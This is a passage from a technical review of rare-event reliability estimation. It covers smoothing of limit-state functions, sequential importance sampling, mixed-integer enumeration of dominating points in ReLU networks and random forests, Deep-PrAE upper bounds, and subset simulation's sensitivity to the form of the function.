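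According to AGI, gradient-based methods do not support runs that crash and return no value, while plain sampling can leave them out. Leaving them out is safe only if crashes are much rarer than failures or unrelated to them. If one run in 1,000 crashes and one in 10,000 fails, the true failure probability could be anywhere from 10⁻⁴ to 1.1×10⁻³, depending on how many of the crashed runs would have been failures. AGI suggests returning a value in the failure range for crashed runs, but adds that searches for the nearest point still do not work.

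## Smoothing the limit state function

The search in the controller example fails because the gradient depends only on nearby values of the limit state function, and the jump is three units away. Smoothing replaces the function with one whose gradient also depends on values farther away. This can give the search a direction, but it sometimes changes the failure probability.

### What each form of smoothing changes

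Softplus replaces relu(z) with τ ln(1 + exp(z/τ)), which rounds off the kink over a width of a few τ. It exceeds relu by at most 0.69τ. In the two-ReLU example with one kink moved to 0.1, the search from (1, −1) stopped at the wrong point, (4, 0). With softplus and τ = 0.1, the same search reaches the nearest failure point, (2.05, 2.05), in three steps. With τ = 0.01, it still stops next to (4, 0), because the kink is 10τ away from (4, 0) and the slope of softplus at that distance is almost zero.

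A second form smooths the failure indicator, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of this indicator is the failure probability. The usual replacement is Φ(−g/σ), which falls gradually from 1 to 0 as g rises. It equals ½ where g = 0, so the failure surface stays in place, but near misses count as partial failures.

Averaging over input noise replaces g(u) with the mean of g(u + sZ), where Z is standard normal. This leaves a linear function unchanged, rounds off kinks and turns a jump into a ramp about s wide. It works on any simulator, but estimating each smoothed value takes many runs.

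An analyst with access to the simulator's code can instead smooth the rule that causes the jump. *A Decomposition Method by Interaction Prediction for the Optimization of Maintenance Scheduling* (2020) relaxes the indicator functions in a model's equations, using a parameter α to set their stiffness. Each relaxed indicator approaches the original as α grows, but approaches 1 everywhere as α goes to zero, where the indicator no longer distinguishes the cases.

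### How much to smooth

In the controller example, g drops by 3 when the sensor error u₂ reaches 3. Averaging over input noise gives

gₛ(u) = 5 − u₁ − 3Φ((u₂ − 3)/s).

The table shows where a search from the origin ends. The last column gives the number of runs of the original g needed for a standard error of 10% when importance sampling is centred at that endpoint. The true failure probability is 3.1×10⁻⁵.

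| Noise s | Search ends at | FORM on the smoothed function | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (5, 0) | 2.9×10⁻⁷ | 13 million |
| 1 | (5.0, 0.09) | 2.9×10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| 1.5 | (3.6, 2.9) | 2.0×10⁻⁶ | 4,500 |
| 3 | (4.1, 1.4) | 7.1×10⁻⁶ | 41,000 |

With s = 1 or less, the slope along u₂ at the origin is at most 0.013, and the search settles next to the old wrong point. With s = 1.5, the slope is 0.11, enough to draw the search towards the jump. The FORM estimate from the smoothed function is still too low by a factor of 15, because the smoothed controller is safe at many inputs where the real one crashes. This error doesn't matter if the analyst uses the point the search finds only as a sampling centre and runs the original g on every sample. The estimate is then unbiased and takes 4,500 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

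These figures exclude the work of smoothing, which is negligible here because the formula is known. For a black-box simulator, the analyst can estimate the slope by multiplying each change in g by the noise that caused it. At the origin with s = 1.5, reducing the standard error of the slope along u₂ to 10% takes about 13,000 runs.

Shrinking the noise in stages moves the smoothed function's nearest failure point back towards the true one, (2, 3). The point is at (2.5, 3.5) when s = 0.5 and at (2.1, 3.2) when s = 0.1. The standard search oscillates on surfaces that bend this sharply, so it needs shorter steps.

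Too much smoothing can also merge failure regions or erase them. If the analyst averages pass-or-fail results, two small failure regions three units apart merge into a single peak midway between them once s reaches 1.5, and the inputs at that peak may be safe. In the earlier strip example, where failure requires u₁ between 2 and 2.001 and g is the distance to the strip, noise of s = 0.3 keeps the average of g above 0.23 everywhere, so the smoothed system never fails.

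### The bias from estimating the smoothed quantity

Smoothing biases the result if the analyst reports the failure probability of the smoothed system. Suppose the failure surface is flat and every input receives extra noise of standard deviation s. Failure then requires u₁ + sZ ≥ β. The left side has variance 1 + s², so the probability changes from Φ(−β) to

Φ(−β/√(1 + s²)).

A smoothed indicator with σ = s gives the same result if g has slope 1, because Φ(−g/σ) is the probability that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes g below zero. The table shows the factor by which the smoothed probability is too high.

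| Noise s | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 41 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 74 | 11,000 |

This bias stays below about 10% only if s is below roughly 0.45/β, which is 0.11 at β = 4. The controller search needed noise about ten times larger, so one level of smoothing may not work for both the search and the reliability estimate.

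For a flat surface, the analyst can undo the bias by multiplying the smoothed index by √(1 + s²). Other shapes need different corrections. For example, the alarm system with 16 detectors also has β = 4, but noise of s = 0.3 multiplies its failure probability by 2.8, compared with 2.0 for the flat surface.

### Sequential importance sampling

Sequential importance sampling starts with strong smoothing and reduces it in stages. Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou, in *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability*, describe a version based on the smoothed indicator Φ(−g/σ):

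1. Draw samples from the standard normal distribution and compute g for each.
2. Give each sample the weight Φ(−g/σ), and choose σ so that the standard deviation of the weights is a set multiple of their mean, typically 1.5.
3. Redraw the samples in proportion to their weights, then move them with a Markov chain, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the normal density multiplied by Φ(−g/σ).
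4. Choose a smaller σ in the same way. Each new weight is the ratio of the new smoothed indicator to the old one.
5. Stop when the ratio of the true indicator to the smoothed one varies little enough between samples.

The estimate is the product of the average weights from all stages and the average ratio of the true indicator to the last smoothed one. Because this ratio restores the true indicator, smoothing doesn't change the quantity being estimated, although chains that are too short can still distort the result. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* that choosing σ takes no extra runs of g. For a flat surface at β = 4 and a slope of 1, the first σ is about 1.7, which raises the smoothed probability to 2.3%.

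The method uses no gradients, so kinks are not a problem for it. Papaioannou and colleagues tested it on the minimum of four functions, which has four important failure regions and a failure probability of 2.2×10⁻³. With 1,000 samples per stage, the method found all four regions. Over 500 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimate was 21% of the true value when each chain ran for ten steps and 49% when each sample moved once.

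The method stalls if g is flat over the safe region. Suppose g is +1 for safe inputs and −1 for failures, with β = 4. A first batch of 1,000 samples has a 97% chance of containing no failure. If it contains none, the weights are equal for every σ, so no σ produces the required variation. The Markov chain doesn't help, because it accepts or rejects a move by comparing the smoothed indicator at the two points. When the values are equal it accepts every move, so the samples spread as they would in plain sampling.

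A flat failure region does not cause this problem. In *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment*, Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022) set g to zero for every failure without harm, because samples need guidance only until they fail. They also give a theorem that each stage has exactly one suitable σ, which is smaller than the one from the stage before. The theorem holds even if g only records pass or fail, but it assumes infinitely many samples, which would always include some failures.

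Their method uses the same smoothed indicator but fits a simple sampling distribution at each stage instead of running Markov chains. One test models a power grid with 46 lines and transformers, each of which fails with probability 0.001. A failure can overload other lines and set off a cascade, so the lost supply changes in jumps as the combination of failures changes. The system fails if at least 30% of demand goes unmet, which has a probability of 9.3×10⁻⁵. The standard version underestimated this probability by 41% on average. If no sample in a stage contained a failure of a particular line, the fitted distribution gave that failure probability zero, and it never appeared again. This biased the estimates, because importance sampling is unbiased only if its distribution can produce every kind of failure.

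Chan and colleagues corrected this by keeping every fitted probability above zero. The average error fell to about 1%. With 5,000 runs, the standard deviation was 14% of the true value, compared with 137% for plain sampling with slightly more runs.

The exact shape of the smoothed indicator matters less. In tests in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020), a logistic curve gave less variable estimates than Φ with few samples per stage and similar estimates with many. Samples can also miss whole failure regions, which is a harder problem. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) lists multiple important regions, local optima and a rapidly varying g as features that make this likely in adaptive methods.

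### Smooth material models

Structural engineers encountered kinks long before they applied FORM to neural networks. In a common model of steel, stress rises linearly with strain until the steel yields, then follows a flatter line. The kink where the lines meet makes the gradient of g discontinuous. Haukaas and Der Kiureghian (2006) report in *Strategies for finding the design point in non-linear finite element reliability analysis* that this discontinuity can stop the design point search from converging, and they replace the kinked model with smooth ones. They also prove that sudden elastic unloading, another abrupt change in the material, does not make the gradient discontinuous.

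Barbato and Conte (2006), in *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses*, measured the effect on a steel frame with two random inputs. With the kinked law, the failure surface consists of flat pieces, and for a roof displacement limit of 42.5 mm, the nearest point on the surface is a corner. The search eventually cycled through the same three points, and two general-purpose optimisers had the same difficulty. Increasing the smooth law's parameter R₀ makes the bend sharper.

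| Steel law | Distance to the surface | Failure probability | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked (exact solution) | 1.29 | 0.910 | Never converges |
| Smooth, R₀ = 20 | 1.44 | 0.925 (FORM) | 7 |
| Smooth, R₀ = 80 | 1.32 | 0.907 (FORM) | 11 |

The failure probabilities are above one half because Barbato and Conte chose an unrealistically low limit so that the nearest point would fall on a kink. The sharper bend brings the distance closer to the exact value, but the search takes more steps. The error of 0.15 in distance at R₀ = 20 barely changes the probability here, but at β = 4 the same error would change the probability by almost a factor of two. In a second test, an earthquake simulation, the estimated rate at which the roof crosses a displacement limit at a given moment was 21 per second with R₀ = 20 and 58 per second with R₀ = 80.

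The search can succeed despite a kink. In *Finite Element Reliability Methods in Earthquake Engineering Practice*, Haukaas (2004) describes a truss with 392 random variables and a kinked steel model, where the search needed only seven evaluations of g and its gradient. FORM gave a failure probability of 0.029. Importance sampling around the point the search found, using 1,000 runs of the kinked model, gave 0.045.

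This precedent applies only partly to learned systems. Steel yields gradually, and Barbato and Conte note that the smooth law agrees very well with experiments on reinforcing bars, so smoothing can make the model more realistic. But the kinks of a ReLU network are part of the system that will be deployed, so replacing ReLU with softplus produces a different system. Its failure probability is of interest only if it is close to that of the original.

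### Smoothing in design optimisation

The zero gradient of a failure count makes it hard to minimise a failure probability. In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) address this for failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. They fit a statistical model to past runs and use it to choose the next one. They use the model's uncertainty to replace the indicator for g with a smooth probability, and they replace the remaining indicator, which marks designs outside the permitted range, with a narrow ramp.

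This smoothing alone was not enough, because almost all random samples lay so far from failure that their gradients were nearly zero. Buckingham and colleagues therefore drew samples with three times the standard deviation and reweighted them. They scored the final designs with about a million samples of the true function and the unsmoothed indicators, so smoothing could worsen a design but not inflate its score. Their best method ranked first or tied for first on 10 of 12 test problems.

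Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, replace the target itself. To find the buffered failure probability, rank all outcomes from the lowest g upwards and keep including them until their average g rises to zero. The share of outcomes included is the buffered failure probability. It covers all the failures and enough near misses to balance them, so it is never below the ordinary failure probability. An equivalent formula is

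buffered probability = minimum over a ≥ 0 of E[max(0, 1 − a·g)],

where E is the average over the random inputs. If g changes continuously with the design, so does an estimate of this average from a fixed set of samples, because each near miss contributes an amount that depends on its value of g. A designer can therefore use standard optimisation algorithms, as *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) points out.

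The drawback is that the result depends on the values of g as well as on which inputs fail. Every function in the next table has the same flat failure surface at β = 4 and the same failure probability, 3.17×10⁻⁵.

| Limit state function | Buffered probability | Multiple of the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 − u₁ | 8.4×10⁻⁵ | 2.7 |
| (4 − u₁)³ | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| +1 if safe, −1 if failed | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 2 |
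| +1 if safe, −10 if failed | 3.5×10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| +1 if safe, 0 if failed | 3.2×10⁻⁵ | 1 |

In the first row, the buffer includes inputs up to 0.24 units short of the failure surface. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) explains that the frequency and size of the failures determine the buffer's width. The method therefore needs g to have a finite average and to measure both how severe a failure is and how close a safe outcome came to failing.

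A pass-or-fail g supplies neither. In the last three rows, the buffered probability is the ordinary one times a number that depends only on how the analyst coded the two outcomes. Its estimate from a fixed set of samples is still a count of failures, so its gradient is still zero. A driving simulator that records a gap of zero for every crash has a similar problem, even if it measures near misses precisely. The average gap over all crashes is already zero, so no near miss enters the buffer.

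## Listing every dominating point of a piecewise-linear model

Smoothing can lead a search to a failure point, but it cannot show that no closer one exists. An optimisation solver can show this for a ReLU network with known weights, and in 2020 Bai and colleagues used one to list all the dominating points. The solver finds the nearest failure point, removes the half-space behind it, and repeats until no failure points remain. The removed half-spaces together cover the failure region, and importance sampling around the dominating points then estimates the failure probability.

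### Turning a network into linear constraints

The solver works on mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Consider one neuron with weighted sum a and output y = relu(a), and suppose that a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. With one extra variable z, which must be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

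y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ hz, y ≤ a − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, the conditions y ≥ a and y ≤ a force y = a, and y ≥ 0 then requires a ≥ 0. If z = 0, the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y = 0, and y ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. The weighted sums between layers are linear, and so is the failure condition g ≤ 0 once every neuron has its own output variable. Minimising |u|² under these constraints gives the nearest failure point.

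Each choice of the z values corresponds to one on-off pattern of the neurons. A network with 200 neurons has up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try. The solver therefore starts by letting every z take any value between 0 and 1. This enlarges the set of inputs that count as failures, so the distance to the nearest of them is a lower bound on β. The solver then fixes the variables one at a time and drops any group of patterns whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the nearest failure point found so far. When no group is left, the solver has proved that no failure point is nearer.

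The bounds l and h affect how fast the solver runs. Take the earlier two-neuron example, g(u) = 4 − relu(u₁) − relu(u₂), with bounds of −10 and 10. If z may be one half, each neuron can output up to 5 at u = 0, so even the origin counts as a failure, and the lower limit stays at zero until the solver has fixed both variables. Tighter bounds speed up the search, and a neuron whose sum never changes sign needs no z at all. But bounds that are too tight exclude real inputs, and the solver then misses failure points without any warning.

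For a random forest, Bai and colleagues use one binary variable per split threshold, equal to 1 if the input lies at or below the threshold. Each leaf also has a variable marking whether the tree's output comes from that leaf, and the leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. At every split, constraints set the leaf variables on the branch not taken to 0. The forest's output is a weighted sum of the leaf variables. The solver uses the thresholds directly, so the zero gradients that stop a FORM search on a forest don't matter. Similar constraints describe max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, and a classifier's choice of the class with the highest score.

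The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of neurons or tree nodes, but the solution time can grow much faster because mixed-integer quadratic optimisation is NP-hard.

### Cutting away half-spaces

The complete method has five steps:

1. Find the nearest failure point a₁.
2. Add the constraint a₁·(u − a₁) < 0, which excludes FORM's half-space at a₁.
3. Solve again to find the nearest failure point outside all the half-spaces excluded so far.
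4. Repeat until the solver proves that no failure point is left.
5. Draw samples from an equal mixture of standard normal distributions centred on the r points found, run g on each sample, and reweight the failures.

The table shows the first four steps on the two-neuron example.

| Solve | Nearest remaining failure point | Distance | Half-space removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | u₁ + u₂ ≥ 4 |
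| 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | u₁ ≥ 4 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 4 | u₂ ≥ 4 |
| 4 | None | | |

The point (4, 0), where the FORM search stopped by mistake, belongs on the list after (2, 2). The constraint in step 2 needs a small margin because a solver treats "less than" as "at most" and would otherwise return (2, 2) again.

Each new constraint excludes some failure points and adds none, so the distances never decrease. This puts an upper limit on the error from stopping early. After the second solve in the example, the analyst knows that every failure point outside the first half-space is at least 4 from the origin. By the earlier upper limits for β = 4, the missed probability is at most 3.4×10⁻⁴, compared with 2.3×10⁻³ for the first half-space. Those limits rise steeply with the number of inputs, so this check is useful only when there are few inputs or the remaining failure points are very far from the origin.

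### What the guarantee covers

In step 5, a failing sample u gets the weight

w(u) = r / [exp(a₁·u − |a₁|²/2) + … + exp(aᵣ·u − |aᵣ|²/2)].

If the list is complete, every failing sample u lies in the half-space of at least one aᵢ, so aᵢ·u ≥ |aᵢ|². The term for that aᵢ is at least exp(β²/2), so no failing sample has a weight above r·exp(−β²/2). In the earlier two-sided example, with failures beyond 4 and −3, a sample near the missed point had a weight of about a billion. With both points on the list, the largest possible weight is 0.022. Ruling out such extreme weights makes the error computed from the samples much more trustworthy.

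The average squared weight, counting safe samples as zero, is therefore at most r·exp(−β²/2)·P. Bai and colleagues prove that for a piecewise-linear model the failure probability P equals exp(−β²/2) times a factor that changes at most polynomially. The variance relative to P² therefore grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, whereas for plain sampling it grows exponentially.

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs (or a mixture of normal distributions, with a separate list for each component), a model with finitely many linear pieces, and a complete list. It also assumes that failure remains possible at every threshold, however high. A random forest does not meet this last condition, because its output cannot exceed the weighted average of its trees' highest leaves. The theorem concerns ever higher thresholds, so it does not strictly apply to a forest, though the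 limit on the weights still holds.

A polynomial bound still allows very fast growth. The alarm system with 16 detectors has a convex failure region, so one solve completes the list and no region can be missed. Importance sampling still needs 180 million runs for a standard error of 10%, because the region has a sharp corner that is hard to sample. If all the thresholds double, it needs 24 billion runs, while plain sampling would need about 2×10²⁸. The number of importance sampling runs eventually grows like the 16th power of β.

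Equal weights also waste samples. In the two-neuron example, a standard error of 10% takes about 850 runs with all three centres but only about 410 with (2, 2) alone, because two-thirds of the mixture's samples come from around points that contribute little to the estimate. Plain sampling needs about 42,000 runs. Bai and colleagues note that unequal weights could improve the mixture, but they don't pursue this.

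### Tests on networks and forests

The first test in the 2022 version of the paper has two inputs and a roughly convex failure region. The solver found one dominating point at (3.37, 2.61) for a network with two layers of 100 neurons, and one at (3.05, 2.65) for a forest of three trees with about 600 nodes each. Finding the first point for the network took 0.2 to 0.44 seconds, with no clear increase as the number of neurons rose from 150 to 200.

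The comparison method drew samples evenly from a square that contained practically all of the relevant failure region. For the most common failures tested, its relative error on the network was twice that of the dominating-point method, so it would need about four times as many samples to reach the same error. For the rarest failures, its relative error was more than five times as large, and it would need about 30 times as many samples.

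In the second test, which used the function with two peaks, each model had two dominating points. The forest's were (0, 4.15) and (3.75, 3.55), close to the network's. The training inputs formed a grid with a spacing of 0.1, and the forest's nonzero coordinates lie halfway between grid values, where the trees place their splits.

The third test is closer to a practical application. It uses data from the MAGIC telescope, which describe light flashes in the atmosphere by ten features. The classifier has to separate flashes caused by gamma rays from those caused by other cosmic rays. Bai and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees, which classified 85.6% of test cases correctly, and a network with two layers of 20 neurons, which classified 87% correctly. They then added normal noise to one correctly classified flash and estimated how often the label changed. The forest had 53 dominating points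 and the network had 217. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. The researchers judge accuracy by these intervals and do not compare the estimates with plain sampling, but the complete lists of dominating points rule out the hidden underestimation described earlier.

### Deep-PrAE: an upper bound for an unknown region

Most simulators are not networks with known weights, so Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) by Arief and colleagues trains a ReLU network to predict which inputs fail and lists that network's dominating points. An ordinary classifier might miss part of the failure region, so the method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if an input fails, any input at least as large in every coordinate also fails.

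Under this assumption, one safe simulation proves that many other inputs are safe. If failures occur only at positive inputs and the simulation at (3, 2) is safe, then every point in the rectangle between the origin and (3, 2) is also safe. The union of the boxes from all safe simulations is certainly safe, and everything outside it counts as a possible failure.

Sampling this outer region directly is inefficient because its jagged boundary has many dominating points. Arief and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the safe and failed simulations. They set its threshold as high as possible while keeping every input classified as safe inside one of the boxes, and they check this condition with a second mixed-integer program. The region classified as unsafe then contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on P. The final samples need only the classifier, which saves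 simulator runs. A lower bound works the same way, using the boxes that each failed simulation proves unsafe.

In the two-dimensional test described earlier, the failure probability was as low as 4.1×10⁻²⁴. The training samples came from the cross-entropy run that had converged to one of the two dominating points. Deep-PrAE still found both because it treats untested regions as possible failures. The upper bound from the boxes alone was up to 100 times looser than Deep-PrAE's, and at the rarest setting its relative error exceeded 500%, compared with about 40% for Deep-PrAE. When Arief and colleagues evaluated the final samples with the true function instead of the classifier, the estimate was about as good as that of a cross-entropy run with two centres.

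Arief and colleagues also tested the ten-step random walk. The upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability, and 30,000 samples brought the relative error below 5%. Plain sampling still had a 15% error after a million samples.

The bound's tightness depends on how close the safe simulations are to the failure surface. The paper's theoretical limit on the excess contains a term that shrinks roughly as the number of training runs to the power −1/d, where d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving this term takes about 33,000 times as many runs. The theorem describes a worst case, and actual bounds can be much tighter.

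### The driving test

In the car-following test mentioned earlier, a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the automated car. The 15 inputs are the throttle changes the car ahead makes every four seconds during a 60-second drive. A parameter sets how hard the automated car can brake: 2 metres per second squared in the weakest setting shown and 4 in a stronger one.

Each method had 10,000 samples, and plain sampling found no crash at any setting. With the weakest brakes, Deep-PrAE's upper bound used 42 dominating points. The boxes alone produced 5,644, and finding them took four times as long. Deep-PrAE's relative error was about a third of the error with the boxes alone. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds with Deep-PrAE, compared with 3.7 months with plain sampling.

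The bound depends on the monotonicity assumption, which has little evidence behind it. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of the first five inputs, with the others held fixed, and every plot looked monotone. Those plots cover at most ten of the 105 possible pairs, and in their discussion they call the problem "close to" monotone. Some inputs could plausibly violate the assumption. For example, if the car ahead brakes harder early on, a later crash could become less likely, because the automated car may already be going slowly when a second emergency occurs.

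### Controllers that switch

A limit state with a jump can still be monotonic. The controller from the section on jumps crashes if u₁ ≥ 5, or if u₁ ≥ 2 and u₂ ≥ 3, so increasing either input never makes it safer. Suppose an analyst knows this and has two safe simulations, at (4.9, 2.9) and (1.9, 6). Every input that is no larger than one of them in both coordinates is then safe. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 5.4×10⁻⁵, which is an upper bound on the failure probability. This bound is 1.7 times the true value, while the FORM estimate was 108 times too low.

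A controller whose second action works better than its first violates the assumption. Suppose a car brakes when u₁ is below 5 and swerves otherwise, and crashes only when u₁ is between 4 and 5. The true failure probability is 3.1×10⁻⁵. If the assumption held, a single safe simulation at u₁ = 6 would imply that everything below 6 is safe and give an upper bound of 10⁻⁹, which is about 32,000 times too low.

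An analyst can test the assumption on existing simulations by looking for a safe point that exceeds a failed point in every coordinate. One such pair means the guarantee does not hold. Finding none is weak evidence when there are many input variables, because few pairs can be compared this way. With 15 variables, only about one random pair in 16,000 has a point that exceeds the other in every coordinate.

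For controllers that aren't monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the failure region monotone, but have not tested it. If the controller is a known network, the mixed-integer program can include its choice between actions as a comparison of scores. The rest of the simulation is harder to include. A 60-second drive with ten decisions per second requires 600 copies of the controller, so a network with 200 neurons would need up to 120,000 binary variables. The physics must also be piecewise linear, but the Intelligent Driver Model contains squares and fourth powers of speeds.

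### Deep Importance Sampling on traffic signs

An upper bound is of limited use for choosing between two good classifiers. Arief, Cen and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, therefore drop the bound and the monotonicity assumption. They train a small ReLU network to predict failures, list its dominating points, and run the real system on every final sample. Errors in the small network affect only where the samples are drawn, so the estimate remains unbiased. But real failures may lie outside the listed half-spaces, where their importance weights have no upper limit, so an underestimate can again go unnoticed. They acknowledge that this guarantee is much weaker than Deep-PrAE's.

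The test estimated how often pixel noise makes a traffic-sign classifier fail. The images had 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 inputs, and the small network had 72 neurons. The search stopped after finding 100 dominating points in 72 hours, although the full list would have been far longer. The table shows how many images each method needed for a reported relative error of 10%, and the ratio of its estimate to that of plain sampling.

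| Method | Images, noise 0.3 | Ratio | Images, noise 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90,239 | 1 | 18,181,798 | 1 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 44,204 | 0.91 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE | 21,203 | 10.0 | 118,370 | 14.3 |

At the lower noise level, the failure probability was about 2×10⁻⁶, and Deep Importance Sampling needed 43 times fewer images than plain sampling. At this failure rate, 18.2 million images contain only about 36 errors, so the plain estimate has a standard error of about 17%. The ratios of 0.91 and 1.02 between the two methods' estimates rule out a large bias but not a modest one.

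By the same arithmetic, plain sampling would need about 50 million images for a standard error of 10%, so the method saves more images than reported. The saving in time is less clear, because a classifier that processes more than about 190 images per second can finish 50 million within the 72 hours the solver needed. Small image classifiers are usually much faster than that, so the method is more promising for slow simulators or much rarer failures.

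### How the list grows

The traffic-sign network has fewer neurons than the two-dimensional test networks, yet each point took 43 minutes on average instead of a fraction of a second. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor guide to the solving time. The traffic-sign problem has 512 times as many inputs, and every point found adds another constraint. The number of points also varies widely:

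| Model | Inputs | Dominating points |
|---|---|---|
| Two-peak network, 150 neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Failure outside a ball, 10 hidden neurons | 5 | 49 |
| Failure outside a ball, 15 hidden neurons | 5 | 80 |
| Failure outside a ball, 20 hidden neurons | 5 | 153 |
| MAGIC forest, 10 trees | 10 | 53 |
| MAGIC network, 40 neurons | 10 | 217 |
| Driving test, Deep-PrAE | 15 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, 72 neurons | 1,024 | Far more than 100 |

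In the ball test by Arief and colleagues, every point beyond a given distance from the origin is a failure. The true failure region has infinitely many dominating points. A larger network uses more flat pieces to follow the round surface more closely, which makes the upper bound tighter but the list of dominating points longer.

In the worst case, the number of dominating points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a system with n inputs fails when |u₁| + … + |uₙ| ≥ c. A network can compute this sum with 2n ReLUs, since |u| = relu(u) + relu(−u). The failure surface has one flat face for every combination of signs, and each face has its own dominating point at the same distance from the origin. With 20 inputs, a network of 40 neurons has 1,048,576 dominating points. Finding them all would take about 87 hours at 0.3 seconds per point, or about 86 years at 43 minutes per point.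 If the points are 8 units from the origin, the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹, so plain sampling is impractical too.

The largest network with a solving time reported in these papers has 200 neurons. The timings date from around 2022 or earlier, and current solvers and computers are probably faster. A faster solver shortens the search for each point, but it doesn't reduce the number of points in a complete list.

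## Subset simulation and its dependence on the function's values

The solver that lists dominating points needs the model's weights. Subset simulation, which Au and Beck proposed in 2001, only needs to evaluate g, without its gradient. It reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events defined by the values of g.

### The steps

Choose thresholds γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γₘ > 0. An input can have g ≤ 0 only if it also has g below every threshold, so the failure probability is a product:

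P = P(g ≤ γ₁) × P(g ≤ γ₂ | g ≤ γ₁) × … × P(g ≤ 0 | g ≤ γₘ).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a few hundred samples. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Draw N samples from the standard normal distribution and run g on each.
2. Set γ₁ so that a fixed share ρ of the samples, usually between 10% and 30%, has g ≤ γ₁. These samples become the seeds of the next level.
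3. Run a Markov chain from each seed, keeping it inside the region g ≤ γ₁, until there are N samples again.
4. Choose the next threshold in the same way from the new samples. When it would be zero or less, set it to zero and count the failures.

The estimate is ρᵐ times the share of failures in the last batch.

A common way to move a chain is the modified Metropolis algorithm, which *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* describes. For each coordinate, the algorithm proposes a value near the current one and accepts it with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(old)), where φ is the standard normal density. It then evaluates g once at the resulting point. If g is above the threshold, the chain stays at its current point and counts it again.

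For the flat surface g(u) = 4 − u₁ and ρ = 0.1, the ideal thresholds are 2.72, 1.67, 0.91 and 0.28. At the last level 31.7% of the samples fail, so the failure probability P is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 3.17×10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples per level this takes 4,600 runs, because the seeds need no new run. If the samples were independent, the standard error would be about 20%, and plain sampling would need about 790,000 runs to match it. The real error is larger because neighbouring samples in a chain are correlated. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the number of levels as roughly the logarithm of P to base ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 an event ten times as rare adds only one level.

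### Only the ranking matters

The thresholds depend only on which samples have the lowest g, and the chains only on whether g is above or below a threshold. Replacing g with an increasing function of g that keeps zero at zero therefore does not change the result. The functions h, h³ and tanh(h) from the first section lead to the same samples, although the FORM search behaved very differently on them.

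Rewriting only one branch of a minimum, however, changes how samples on that branch rank against samples on the other branches. Vořechovský's objection to methods that depend on the form of g applies to subset simulation in this case. Subset simulation must keep enough samples at every level in the region that will eventually contain most failures, and it can do so only if the values of g there rank low enough at the early levels.

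### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, built two-dimensional cases in which the ranking misleads the method. He used 500 samples per level, ρ = 0.1 and chains of ten samples.

The first case is a ReLU-like function, continuous and linear in pieces. The system fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, and g is the smaller of two margins:

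- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, then 4 − u₁
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, then 0.5 − 0.1u₂

The first margin falls slowly and then fast, while the second falls fast and then slowly. The nearest failure point is (4, 0), and 99% of the failure probability lies on that side, where u₁ is large. But at the second threshold, about 0.27, an input qualifies if u₂ ≥ 2.33 or if u₁ ≥ 3.73, and inputs that meet the u₁ condition make up only 1% of those that qualify. A set of 50 seeds therefore contains an average of 0.5 from the u₁ side. Even with independent samples, about 62% of runs would have no seeds there. A run that loses the u₁ side and never recovers it ends with an estimate near Φ(−5) = 2.9×10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

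Breitung's second case tests whether the estimate is invariant to changes in the limit-state function that leave the failure surface unchanged. Failure means u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. With g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), subset simulation correctly gives about Φ(−4). He then replaces the second branch, 4 + u₂, with the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5, which is also zero at u₂ = −4. He reports that the samples now converge towards (5, 0) and that the estimate drops to Φ(−5), again about 110 times too low.

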